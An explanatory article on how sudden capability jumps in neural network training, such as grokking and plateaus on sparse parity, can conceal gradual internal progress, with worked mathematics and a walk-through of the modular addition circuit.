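# Hidden gradual progress beneath sudden capability jumps in neural network training

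## Sudden jumps in training and what "gradual" could mean

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights through many small corrections. On some tasks, the network's scores hardly move for most of training, a stretch researchers call a plateau, and then rise from chance level to near-perfect in a comparatively short time. Since 2022, researchers have looked inside small networks that behave this way. In several of them, the mechanism that eventually produced the right answers was developing well before the scores rose. Whether this development also improved the network's predictions along the way varies by task, and it affects which mechanisms we should expect training to build.

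### Loss, gradients and held-back examples

A network that picks among several answers gives each one a score, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network predicts. A common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the right answer. With 97 possible answers, the loss is ln 97, or about 4.6, if the network gives every answer the same probability, and it falls to zero if the network gives the right answer a probability of 1.

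Gradient descent is the usual procedure for lowering the loss. At each step it works out, for every weight, how much a small nudge to that weight would raise or lower the loss. These slopes together make up the gradient. It then moves all the weights a short distance in the downhill direction. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, give the update in a form that amounts to

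$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss averaged over a batch of examples, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The remaining symbol, λ, is weight decay. When λ is above zero every weight shrinks slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient keeps pushing it up. For plain gradient descent this has the same effect as lowering a penalised loss, meaning the training loss plus a charge for large weights. Many of the experiments on sudden jumps use optimisers called Adam and AdamW, which rescale the step for each weight separately, and there the equivalence is only approximate.

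Training loss is the loss on the examples a network learns from, and test loss is the loss on examples researchers hold back from training. The gap between them matters because a large enough network can bring its training loss close to zero by memorizing each answer, which doesn't help it on new inputs.

Accuracy, the share of examples on which the top-scoring answer is the right one, is a cruder measure than loss. Suppose a network gives a wrong answer 40% probability, and over many steps the right answer's probability rises from 1% to 39%. The loss on that example falls from 4.6 to 0.9, but the accuracy stays at zero. One more small change then makes the network's answer correct. Some sudden jumps are only this effect, which is why the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends reporting continuous quantities alongside accuracy. The most studied jumps also appear in the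 loss, so changing the measure doesn't remove them.

To see what happens during a plateau, researchers have to look at the weights. A circuit is a set of weights that carry out an identifiable computation. A memorising circuit stores individual training answers, while a generalising circuit computes answers by a rule that also works on new inputs. A progress measure is a quantity, computed from the network's insides or from deliberately altered outputs, that changes smoothly before the visible jump and is tied to the jump's cause. Barak and colleagues introduced the idea. Most progress measures are found in hindsight because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually work out the finished mechanism first and then go back through saved copies of the network to see when it grew.

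### Grokking

A team at OpenAI discovered the best-known sudden jump by accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, a team member went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run. The network had long since fitted its training examples but was failing on everything else, and engineers normally stop training at that point. When the team looked again, the network was correctly answering examples it hadn't been trained on. They named the effect grokking, after Robert Heinlein's word for understanding something so completely that the observer merges with it.

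In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks to fill in the blanks in an operation table, which is like a multiplication table with entries missing. Their main example is division modulo 97, where x divided by y is the number that, when multiplied by y, leaves the same remainder as x after division by 97. For example, one divided by two is 49, because twice 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. There are 9,312 such equations, and the network trained on half of them. It was a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4, or that the symbols were numbers.

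Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-back equations barely rose until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. Test loss rose from around step 100 to around step 100,000, then fell. By those figures, the climb in accuracy lasted longer than the flat stretch before it. It looks abrupt partly because the steps are plotted on a logarithmic axis. "Sudden" here means late and steep relative to how quickly the network fitted its training data, and some other cases of grokking are much sharper.

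The delay depends heavily on how much data the network has. Power and colleagues trained on different fractions of another table, which combines rearrangements of five objects. When the fraction was around 25 to 30%, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%, while the time needed to fit the training examples barely changed. With plentiful data, the two curves rose more or less together and there was no grokking. On the table for x³ + xy² + y, however, the network never generalised, even with 95% of the entries to learn from. Weight decay helped more than anything else the team tried, more than halving the data required compared with most of the alternatives. The team left it out of the division run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin.

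### Jumps on fresh data

A second kind of jump involves no memorising. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to read sixteen numbers, copy the first, and output the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. They drew 256 new sequences at every step. With about 10¹⁹ possible sequences, the same one almost never appeared twice, so memorising answers would not have helped, and training loss and test loss were effectively equal. The loss stayed at a poor value for a while and then dropped quickly to its optimum, while accuracy rose sharply. During the plateau, the network could already copy the first number but got most of the sums wrong.

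The two plateaus raise different questions. In grokking, the training loss is already near zero, so the training examples produce very little gradient, and the question is why the network changes at all. With fresh data, the error is still large, and the question is why gradient descent takes so long to start reducing it. An explanation that relies on removing memorised answers can't apply to the fresh-data case, because there are none to remove.

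The two are related, though, because a single task can produce either. Barak and colleagues studied sparse parity, in which the network sees a long string of +1s and −1s and must say whether the number of −1s in a few secret positions is odd or even. When the network trained on fresh examples at every step, its error plateaued and then dropped. When it reused a small fixed sample with weight decay, it grokked. Neel Nanda's post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* reports the same switch on several other tasks, including five-digit addition, where training on 700 of some ten billion possible sums produced grokking. Nanda interprets grokking as what a fresh-data jump becomes when data are scarce and something, such as weight decay, favours the simpler solution. The experiments support that fairly well for toy tasks, but Nanda labels the explanation of why it happens as speculative.

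### Jumps between models of different sizes

The word "emergence" also covers a third phenomenon, which is easy to confuse with these. Researchers train networks of increasing size and find that the small ones fail at some task while the large ones succeed. Each point on a graph of these results is the final score of a separately trained network, so the graph can't show whether a circuit formed slowly or quickly during training.

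In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of different random starting points. At many network sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of networks that could handle longer numbers than they had trained on and one of networks that couldn't. The clusters remained when the team replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss. Above a minimum size, the share of successes rose fairly smoothly as the networks grew, even where the typical result jumped. These findings complicate both the view of some researchers that an ability becomes available at a particular size and the view of others that the jump is an artefact of pass-or-fail scoring.

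In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia, a family of language models with publicly saved training checkpoints, at five sizes with ten random starts each. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at unpredictable points in training, and on average earlier in the larger models. Some of the small models never acquired it. If one compares sizes at the same training step, these jumps during training will show up as a jump across sizes.

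### Three meanings of "gradual"

Calling a sudden jump gradual underneath can mean that the weights changed a little at each step, that the useful circuit formed steadily, or that each stage of the circuit's formation lowered the loss. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

The weights nearly always change only a little at each step, because the learning rate is small. We learn very little from this about whether a network is making gradual progress, since it would be just as true if the weights drifted at random for 100,000 steps and then reached a solution by chance.

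Testing whether the useful circuit forms steadily requires a progress measure. Gopalani and Hu tracked how much of the network's attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier parts of its input, fell on the numbers relevant to each sum. That share was already rising while the loss barely moved, and it rose more gradually than the loss fell. The Pythia results look less smooth. Baherwani and colleagues found that attention patterns went from roughly uniform to clearly organised between one saved checkpoint and the next, though the later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which could hide a more gradual change. Even for grokking, the question isn't settled. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) calls what the network does during the delay an open question and proposes that it is searching for the right subspace, a restricted set of directions in which the solution lies.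 Starting the network in that subspace cut the median time to grok from 64,050 steps to 150. This is strong evidence that finding the subspace takes up most of the delay. It is weaker evidence that the network approaches the subspace steadily, although the delay did shrink the closer the network started to it.

The strongest reading of "gradual" is that each stage of the circuit's formation lowers the loss. A stage here has to span many steps, because single steps can raise the loss. Gradient descent is guaranteed to lower the loss at each step only while the sharpness, a measure of how strongly the loss surface curves, stays below 2/η, as *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (2022) explains. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that in ordinary training the sharpness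 tends to hover just above that limit, while the training loss fluctuates over short periods but falls over long ones.

It also matters which loss one means. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a transformer on modular addition and found that its generalising circuit formed steadily over some 8,000 steps while training loss and test loss both stayed flat. The total size of the weights fell during those steps, which suggests that forming the circuit lowered the penalised loss (the training loss plus a penalty on large weights). In a simpler parity task, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, even saw the training loss rise slightly just before the network generalised, as it gave up a little accuracy in its predictions for smaller weights. However, a loss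 curve that looks flat on a graph may still slope very slightly, and a very slight slope is enough to steer gradient descent.

Whether progress can be gradual also affects whether training could produce an internal planner, a circuit that represents possible future actions and outcomes and chooses the present output by comparing them. A planner would need several parts, including ways to represent the options, predict where each leads and rank the results. If those parts lower the loss only when all of them are in place, a network with half a planner predicts no better than one with none. Gradient descent then has no gradient towards the missing parts, weight decay shrinks the existing ones, and small steps may never build the planner. If the parts help separately, for example because predicting outcomes is useful even to a network that never compares them, training can acquire each on its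 own and the planner may form piece by piece. The post on grokking raises the same difficulty about a much simpler mechanism, a pair of attention components that continue repeated sequences and are useful only in combination. Transformers learn it anyway. Nanda's favoured guess is that crude versions of the two components are already slightly useful together, which would mean the mechanism helps before it is complete.

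## Why steady growth inside a network can leave the loss flat

A partly formed mechanism can be slightly useful without visibly lowering the loss, mainly because each layer scales the signal that passes through it. The strength of a path through several layers is therefore a product of weights, and when the weights are small, their product is much smaller than any of them. If three weights along a path each start at 0.01, the path passes on one millionth of its input. Each weight can double twice before the output visibly changes.

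### Growth when weights multiply

Suppose that a network's output is the product of k weights, that the right output is 1, and that the loss is half the squared error. If all the weights start at the same value u, they stay equal, and the loss is

$$L=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-u^k\right)^2$$

To find the gradient for one weight, hold the others still. A nudge to that weight changes the output by the nudge times the product of the other k − 1 weights, and the benefit is proportional to the error that remains, $1-u^k$. With very small steps, a limit known as gradient flow, each weight therefore follows

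$$\frac{du}{dt}=u^{k-1}\left(1-u^k\right)$$

Here t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.01 one unit of time is 100 steps.

The factor in brackets stays close to 1 until the output is well on its way, so the length of the wait depends on the other factor, $u^{k-1}$. A single weight (k = 1) starts climbing at full speed. With two weights, each grows in proportion to its own size, like money earning compound interest. With three, growth is proportional to the square of the weight, so the interest rate itself starts out tiny and rises as the weight grows. Starting every weight at 0.01 and solving the equation gives these times:

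| Weights multiplied (k) | Output at the start | Time to reach 10% of the target | Time to reach 90% | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 4,998.6 | 5,000.4 | 1.8 |

The climb from 10% to 90% takes about two units of time in every row. Only the wait before the climb varies. It takes up about 60% of the run with two weights (k = 2) and 98% with three (k = 3). The third weight also makes the wait more sensitive to the starting weights. Halving them adds only 0.7 of a unit to the wait with two weights, but doubles it with three.

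In the three-weight case, the loss barely moves for most of the plateau even though the weights are growing. By time 50, each weight has doubled to 0.02 and the output has grown eightfold, but the loss has only fallen from 0.499999 to 0.499992. At time 90, the weights are ten times their starting size and the loss is still 0.499. It then falls to about 0.405 at time 98 and 0.005 at time 100. The weights' growth is "steady" only in the sense that it never stalls or reverses. Each weight takes 50 time units to go from 0.01 to 0.02, then makes about half of its total growth between times 98 and 100.

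The loss falls throughout. Combining the two equations gives its rate of change:

$$\frac{dL}{dt}=-k\,u^{2k-2}\left(1-u^k\right)^2$$

Both factors that depend on u are squares, so the right-hand side is negative and the loss falls whenever u is between 0 and 1. For three weights, the loss initially falls by 3 × 10⁻⁸ per unit of time. At its fastest, it falls by about a third per unit of time, which is about ten million times faster. This uninterrupted fall is gradual progress in the strongest of the three senses set out earlier, although the first 95 units of time would look like a horizontal line on an ordinary graph.

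The growth can fail in two ways. The first involves weights that are exactly zero. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the product of all the other weights. A single zero weight can therefore still grow if the others are nonzero, but if two are zero, every product contains a zero and no weight changes. Random starting weights are almost never exactly zero, so training usually starts with at least a small amount of every factor.

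The second is weight decay. When three weights are at 0.01, the push on each is 0.0001 per unit of time, and a decay rate above 0.01 overwhelms it. The weights then shrink, even though growing them would have lowered the training loss at every step. Two weights at 0.01 get a push of 0.01 each, so they would still grow at a decay rate nearly a hundred times higher. Training therefore may not follow a path even if it steadily lowers the training loss, and the more factors have to grow together from small values, the less decay it takes to stop them.

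### Deep linear networks

This growth law simplifies results by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They studied deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a grid of weights. A single layer could compute the same thing as a stack of them, but stacking changes how the network learns. This is why *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes deep linear networks as a tractable model of what depth alone does to learning.

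Saxe and colleagues began with a network with one hidden layer, and they assumed that the inputs were uncorrelated with one another and equally variable. They then split the relationship between inputs and outputs in the training data into independent patterns, called modes. Each mode pairs one combination of inputs with one combination of outputs, and it has a strength, s. From suitable starting weights, the modes don't interfere with each other, and the network's grasp of each one depends on just two numbers, a for the first set of connections and b for the second:

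$$\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab)$$

Setting a = b and s = 1 gives the growth law above with k = 2. For deeper networks they tracked the whole product, $p=u^k$, instead of a single weight. In that form, with s = 1, the law reads

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=k\,p^{\,2-2/k}\,(1-p)$$

The product never falls as it rises towards s, and its S-shaped curve can be nearly flat before it becomes steep. The time a mode takes is roughly inversely proportional to its strength, so a network with several modes of different strengths goes through several plateaus and drops in a single run. *Neural networks* (2023), a review chapter, describes this as learning "mode by mode", and notes that the same mathematics reproduces some patterns in how children's concepts develop, such as becoming more finely divided over time.

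Saxe and colleagues tested the formula outside the idealised case by training two networks on 32 input patterns, each paired with a list of 1,000 features. One was a linear network that started from small random weights instead of the special starting point, and the other included a nonlinear step (the tanh function). The formula was a reasonable approximation to the learning curves of both. They warned that the match for the nonlinear network probably depended on the problem, and they didn't expect the formula to stay accurate once a network moves beyond the nearly linear behaviour that small weights produce.

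In the table above, adding a fourth weight multiplies the wait by fifty, but each weight there starts at 0.01, so the product shrinks with every weight added. Saxe and colleagues also found that if the product starts at a fixed strength instead, and the learning rate is tuned to the depth, the extra delay stays finite however many layers there are. They checked this by training linear networks of 3 to 100 layers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with every mode starting at a strength of 0.001. Learning times levelled off as depth increased. So a long plateau is mainly a sign that the product started out very small, and depth matters mostly because multiplying more small weights together makes the product smaller.

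Training can also escape the plateaus in these networks. With one hidden layer, every point where the gradient is zero is either a best possible solution or a saddle, a point from which the loss decreases in at least one direction. During a plateau, the network is moving slowly away from a saddle.

### A task with no partial credit

A linear relationship is easy to learn, so deep linear networks can't show whether steady growth also explains jumps on hard problems. The best-understood hard case is sparse parity, the task on which Barak and colleagues produced both kinds of jump. Each input is a string of n entries, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the entries in k secret positions. With 50 entries and three secret positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. Each labelled example rules out about half of the remaining sets, so twenty examples are usually enough to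 identify the right one, and the difficulty is the amount of computation needed to find it.

Suppose the secret positions are 1, 2 and 3, and a learner guesses 1, 2 and 7. The product of the guessed entries matches the label exactly when entries 3 and 7 are equal, which happens half the time. If the learner guesses only 1 and 2, the product matches the label when entry 3 is +1, which is also half the time. Every wrong guess scores 50% on average, whether it contains two of the secret positions or none, so a learner that knows only how often its guesses are right can't tell when it is getting closer. Parity is an example of what later sections call a leap, meaning a group of parts that lowers the loss only when all of them are present.

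This argument has a formal version in the statistical query model, where a learner receives approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples. At a fixed level of precision, any such learner needs on the order of $n^k$ queries to find a secret of size k, which is hardly better than trying every set. Gradient descent is close to this type of learner because it works with noisy averages of gradients.

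A program that can use individual examples has a much faster method. If each entry is written as 0 or 1, every labelled example becomes a linear equation modulo 2, and the program can solve about n of these equations in roughly $n^3$ operations. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses parity as its standard example of a pattern that can be found with exact equations but not with averages. But the method requires every label to be correct. If a random fraction of the labels are flipped, some of the equations are false, and standard elimination combines them with the true ones.

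Researchers have long believed that learning noisy sparse parity takes $n^{\Omega(k)}$ time, meaning n raised to a power that grows at least in proportion to k, even when the noise is low. Barak and colleagues trace this conjecture to Michael Alekhnovich in 2003, and it was still unproven in the autumn of 2026. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (September 2026) lists as an open question whether any algorithm can learn parities of unrestricted size from noisy labels in polynomial time. For sparse secrets, *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise (extended abstract)* reports that earlier methods needed at least about $(n/k)^{k/2}$ operations. This exponent is half that of trying every set, but it still grows with k.

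Some of the recent evidence concerns a related problem, noisy k-XOR, in which each example involves only a few entries and the secret can be large. Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, reports that nobody yet knows in which regimes this problem is easy, and cites evidence that it takes close to $n^{\Omega(k)}$ time when the noise is high. This supports the older belief only indirectly, because a sparse secret is extra structure that makes recovery easier (*Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic*, 2026).

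Ordinary networks learn sparse parity anyway, at least on small problems. Barak and colleagues tried fifteen network designs on strings of 10, 20 and 30 entries with two to four secret positions, using batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. Every combination had a learning rate at which at least 5 of 25 trials succeeded within 100,000 steps. In nearly all the designs, the error stayed on a long plateau and then dropped rapidly.

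### What the gradient contains during the plateau

The gradient can be informative even when a partly correct guess at the set of input bits doesn't lower the loss. Early in training, the network's output is a blend of small contributions from a great many parities, rather than a guess at one particular set. The gradient measures how changing each weight would alter the agreement between that blend and the label.

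We can see this in a small case of an example from Barak and colleagues. A single neuron adds up five inputs, each +1 or −1 and each multiplied by a weight of 1, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The label is the product of the first two inputs. The example uses the correlation loss, which is minus the label times the output, so the loss falls when the output is large for label +1 and small for label −1. The push on each weight is the average, over all 32 possible input strings, of the label times that weight's input, counting strings that leave the neuron off as zero. The neuron is on when most of the inputs are +1, which is true of 16 strings.

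For entry 1, the label times the entry is entry 2, because entry 1 times itself is always 1. Entry 2 is +1 in 11 of the 16 strings and −1 in 5, so the push is 6/32. For entry 3, which isn't part of the secret, the label times the entry is the product of entries 1, 2 and 3. That product is +1 in 7 of the strings and −1 in 9, so the push is −2/32. The gradient is three times as large in magnitude on the secret positions as on the others, which is enough to identify them even though one neuron of this kind can't compute parity.

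The same cancellation happens in general. Multiplying the label by an entry from the secret set removes that entry and leaves a product of k − 1 entries, while multiplying by any other entry gives a product of k + 1. The gradient for each weight is therefore the correlation between the neuron's on-off switch and a parity of k − 1 or k + 1 entries, which is called a Fourier coefficient. There is a Fourier gap when every relevant coefficient for k − 1 entries is larger in magnitude than every one for k + 1 entries, by at least some margin γ.

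The gap exists in the population gradient, which averages over every possible input. Training uses only a noisy estimate of that gradient, computed from a batch of examples. For a neuron that starts with equal weights, γ is of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, and detecting it above the noise takes roughly $n^{k-1}$ examples. With 51 entries and four secret positions, that is about 130,000 examples, ignoring constant factors.

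Training on small batches can still pick out the secret set because small updates accumulate over many steps. For a weight outside the set, the updates from successive batches are mostly random and largely cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of steps. The updates to a weight inside the set also have a consistent component, whose total grows in proportion to the number of steps. After a hundred times as many steps, the consistent part is a hundred times larger and the random part only ten times larger. In Barak and colleagues' plots of individual weights, the loss began to fall visibly only once the weights on the secret positions had outgrown all the others. They also found that, for a neuron with a sine-wave response, the Fourier gap widened during training, so the consistent component was getting stronger as well as accumulating. Their theory doesn't explain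 the widening.

Their proof that a standard two-layer network learns parity requires an even k, starting weights of a special form and batches of around $n^k$ examples. With batches that large, the secret positions stand out after a single step, so there is no plateau to explain. The case for slow accumulation in ordinary networks therefore rests on experiments. To test whether gaps exist for more usual random starting weights, the team calculated exact gradients over all 32,768 strings of 15 entries. A sizable fraction of the random starts had gaps about as large as those in the proof.

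### A proven plateau

To prove that a long plateau occurs, Barak and colleagues designed a network whose training they could solve exactly. It divides the string into k blocks of length n′, and they assume that each block contains exactly one secret position. The network takes a weighted sum within each block and multiplies the sums.

Under the correlation loss, the population gradient is zero for every weight on an irrelevant entry. The push on the relevant weight in one block is the product of the relevant weights in all the other blocks. If they start equal, each relevant weight v follows

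$$\frac{dv}{dt}=v^{k-1}$$

This is the same growth law without the factor that slows growth near the target. That factor is absent because the correlation loss keeps falling as the output grows. When k is at least 3, the solution grows to infinity in a finite time.

In an example with four blocks of 100 entries, every weight starts at 1. In each block, the 99 irrelevant entries add up to a random number of typical size ten, and the relevant entry contributes one. The network's answers stay close to coin flips until the relevant weights are comparable in size to that random sum. Each relevant weight has to grow to about 5 before the error rate falls to 49%, and solving the equation shows that 96% of the time needed to reach a perfect score has passed by then. With blocks of 1,000 entries, the share is 99.6%.

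The general theorem compares T(0.49), the time at which the error first reaches 49%, with T(0), the time at which it reaches zero:

$$\frac{T(0.49)}{T(0)}\;\geq\;1-O\!\left((n')^{\,1-k/2}\right)$$

The right-hand side approaches 1 as the blocks get longer, and does so faster when there are more secret positions. The result applies to gradient flow with k of at least 3 when the product of the relevant starting weights is positive, as it is for half of all random starts. A companion theorem covers ordinary training on batches of any size. From the same half of starts, and with a suitable learning rate schedule, the network learns the secret within about $(n')^{2k-1}$ steps.

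The theorem is about the error rate, which measures only whether each answer has the right sign and so, like other thresholded scores, can hide gradual progress. The expected correlation loss equals minus the product of the relevant weights, and it falls throughout the plateau. This is consistent with parity being a leap. A learner restricted to whole parts gains nothing until it has all k, but a network can have a small amount of every part at once, and increasing them all together lowers the loss from the start.

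Both the network and the arrangement of one secret position per block are artificial. Without that arrangement, the gradient also pushes the irrelevant weights, and the analysis has to account for the Fourier gap. The theorem shows that gradient descent can make continuous progress while the error curve stays flat. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens in ordinary networks.

### Evidence against random search

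Barak and colleagues collected several observations that count against the obvious alternative to hidden progress, which is that training makes no progress during the plateau, though some of these observations rule out less than others. Under that alternative, the gradient carries no useful signal, and noise from the random batches moves the weights around until they reach a solution by luck.

The running time is the weakest evidence against random search. On small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. A random search over the weights should take time exponential in n, because random weights are exponentially unlikely to be near a solution. But a search that tried random sets of k positions would also take about $n^k$ attempts, so the running time alone can't rule it out. That kind of search is implausible because nothing in the network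 would restrict it to small sets, let alone sets of the right size.

The distribution of finishing times is much harder to explain by luck. In a search by independent random guesses, every guess has the same chance of success, so the most likely finishing time is the first attempt. About 1% of searches would succeed within the first hundredth of the average time, or about 10,000 in a million. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials, and none finished far ahead of the median. Some took much longer, so luck did affect how slow a run could be.

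Most of that luck came from the starting weights. When the team trained several times from the same starting weights, with different random examples each time, the loss curves were very similar. Changing the starting weights changed the length of the plateau. If training were a search driven by noise in the batches, the plateau's length should depend mainly on the random examples instead. The growth law predicts a strong dependence on the starting weights, since small differences in them make large differences to the plateau's length.

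The team also varied the network's width from one neuron to three million, with 1,000 runs at each setting. Beyond a certain width the finishing times levelled off, and the extra neurons mainly reduced the number of very slow runs. If each neuron were searching independently, a network with a thousand times as many neurons should finish about a thousand times sooner. The levelling off is what one would expect if every neuron has to go through the same sequence of amplification.

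On longer strings, the running time grew faster than the power law that fitted the short ones. Random guessing over sets wouldn't produce this change, so Barak and colleagues count it as further evidence against search. It also means that their near-optimal running times hold only for small problems. They suspect that during a long run the weights drift away from the region where the gap in the gradient is clear.

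All of these tests treat the network as a black box. The team also tracked a progress measure inside it, the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance rose during the plateau and differed clearly from the same distance in a network trained on random labels. They defined a progress measure broadly, as anything about the state of training that helps to predict how long remains. They acknowledge that even a program checking candidate sets in alphabetical order has one, its place in the list. Finding a progress measure therefore rules out only searches without memory. The weight measure is convincing here because the gradient analysis explains why these particular weights should move.

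The networks were very unlikely to be using the quick equation-solving method, because a network could still learn from noisy labels. Barak and colleagues trained a network of 100 neurons on strings of 50 entries with three secret positions, and flipped up to 49% of the labels at random. With enough training, it still learned the secret positions and scored well on correctly labelled strings. Unlike ordinary elimination, averaging over many examples can cope with that much noise.

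### How the plateau depends on the network

Whether the error plateaus on the parity task depends partly on the network's design. Two of the fifteen designs had no plateau. Both were two-layer networks, with 100 and 1,000 neurons, in which each neuron raises its weighted sum to the power k instead of cutting it off at zero. Their error began to fall immediately, at a roughly constant rate, and it fell faster with more neurons and larger batches. Networks with the standard cut-off neurons had plateaus at every batch size. The examples and the secret were of the same kind for both types of network, and partly correct guesses were just as worthless. Barak and colleagues leave open why only one type had a plateau. Even so, the comparison shows that a long plateau alone isn't evidence that a task offers no gradual route to a solution.

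A smaller experiment by Barak and colleagues bears more directly on how training can build something out of parts that depend on each other. They trained networks whose neurons square their weighted sums. With three layers, such a network can compute the parity of four entries by computing two parities of two entries and then combining them. Training the first layer alone gives a population gradient of exactly zero on its weights, because nothing a single squaring layer can compute is correlated with a parity of more than two entries. Training the layers one at a time therefore can't get started. When the team trained all the layers together, all ten random starts reached 100% accuracy within 20,000 steps. Four-layer networks learned parities of six entries within 50,000 steps, and some learned parities of seven or eight when given ten times as many steps. The later layers began with random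 weights, but these were enough to give the first layer a nonzero gradient.

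## The modular addition circuit that forms before test loss falls

In the parity experiments, Barak and colleagues knew in advance which weights had to grow, but Nanda and colleagues had to study their finished modular addition network to work out what method it had learned.

The network was a one-layer transformer that took inputs of the form "a b =", with a and b between 0 and 112, and was trained to output the remainder of a + b after division by 113. Four attention heads combined information about the two numbers, and 512 ReLU neurons processed the result. Of the 12,769 possible pairs, the team used 30% (about 3,800) for training and the rest for testing. They trained the network for 40,000 epochs, each a single step on the whole training set, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low until around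 epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because a clock face starts again after twelve. Each hour is 30°, so ten is 300° and five is 150°. Together they make 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, or three o'clock.

A network can represent an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. It can then add two angles using the standard identities:

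$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y)=\sin x\cos y+\cos x\sin y$$

Ten o'clock has a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.866, and five hours has a cosine of −0.866 and a sine of 0.5. The first identity gives −0.433 + 0.433 = 0, and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The point (0, 1) lies at 90°, so the answer is three. The network can pick that answer from a list by scoring each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The candidate three gets a score of 1, two and four get 0.87, and nine, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

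Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer had learned this method, using five circles at once, each with 113 positions instead of twelve. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, so adding 1 moves the number k/113 of a full turn. At frequency 14, for example, that is about 45°. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which the team called its key frequencies.

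The calculation begins in the embedding, a lookup table that holds a list of values for each number. This table supplies the cosine and sine of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$. The attention heads and neurons then multiply these values together and combine the products into the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$. The output weights hold the cosine and sine of $w_k c$ for every candidate answer c, and a third identity turns the two sets of values into $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. The network adds up the results for all five frequencies, so the logit for c is approximately

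$$\text{logit}(c)\approx\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each frequency.

When c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113 and every cosine equals 1. A single frequency would therefore be enough in principle, but some wrong answers would come very close. Take 60 + 70 = 130, for which the right answer is 17. With all the strengths set to 1, four of the candidates score as follows:

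| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |
| 16 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |

At frequency 14, the wrong answer 9 scores almost as high as the correct answer, 17, because eight steps of 14 positions make 112, just short of a full turn. At frequency 35, the same answer lands nearly opposite 17 on the circle. No wrong answer totals more than 2.59 over all five frequencies. A wrong answer doesn't score higher for being numerically close to the right one, as the score for 16 shows.

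### Checks on the mechanism

A formula can match a network's outputs without describing how the network produces them, so Nanda and colleagues looked for the algorithm at several points inside the network. The embedding contained significant amounts of only six of the 56 distinct frequencies possible with 113 numbers, and the later parts of the network used five of those six. The sum of cosines above accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. The cosine or sine of $w_k(a+b)$ accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance in each signal that the output weights receive from the neurons.

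They then altered the network to see which parts it needed. Removing any one key frequency from the logits increased the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the test loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. Both losses are so small that the improvement has no practical value, but the loss would have risen if the discarded parts had been useful. In the opposite test, they blocked the signals that carry the key frequencies from the neurons to the logits. The loss rose to 5.27, above the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

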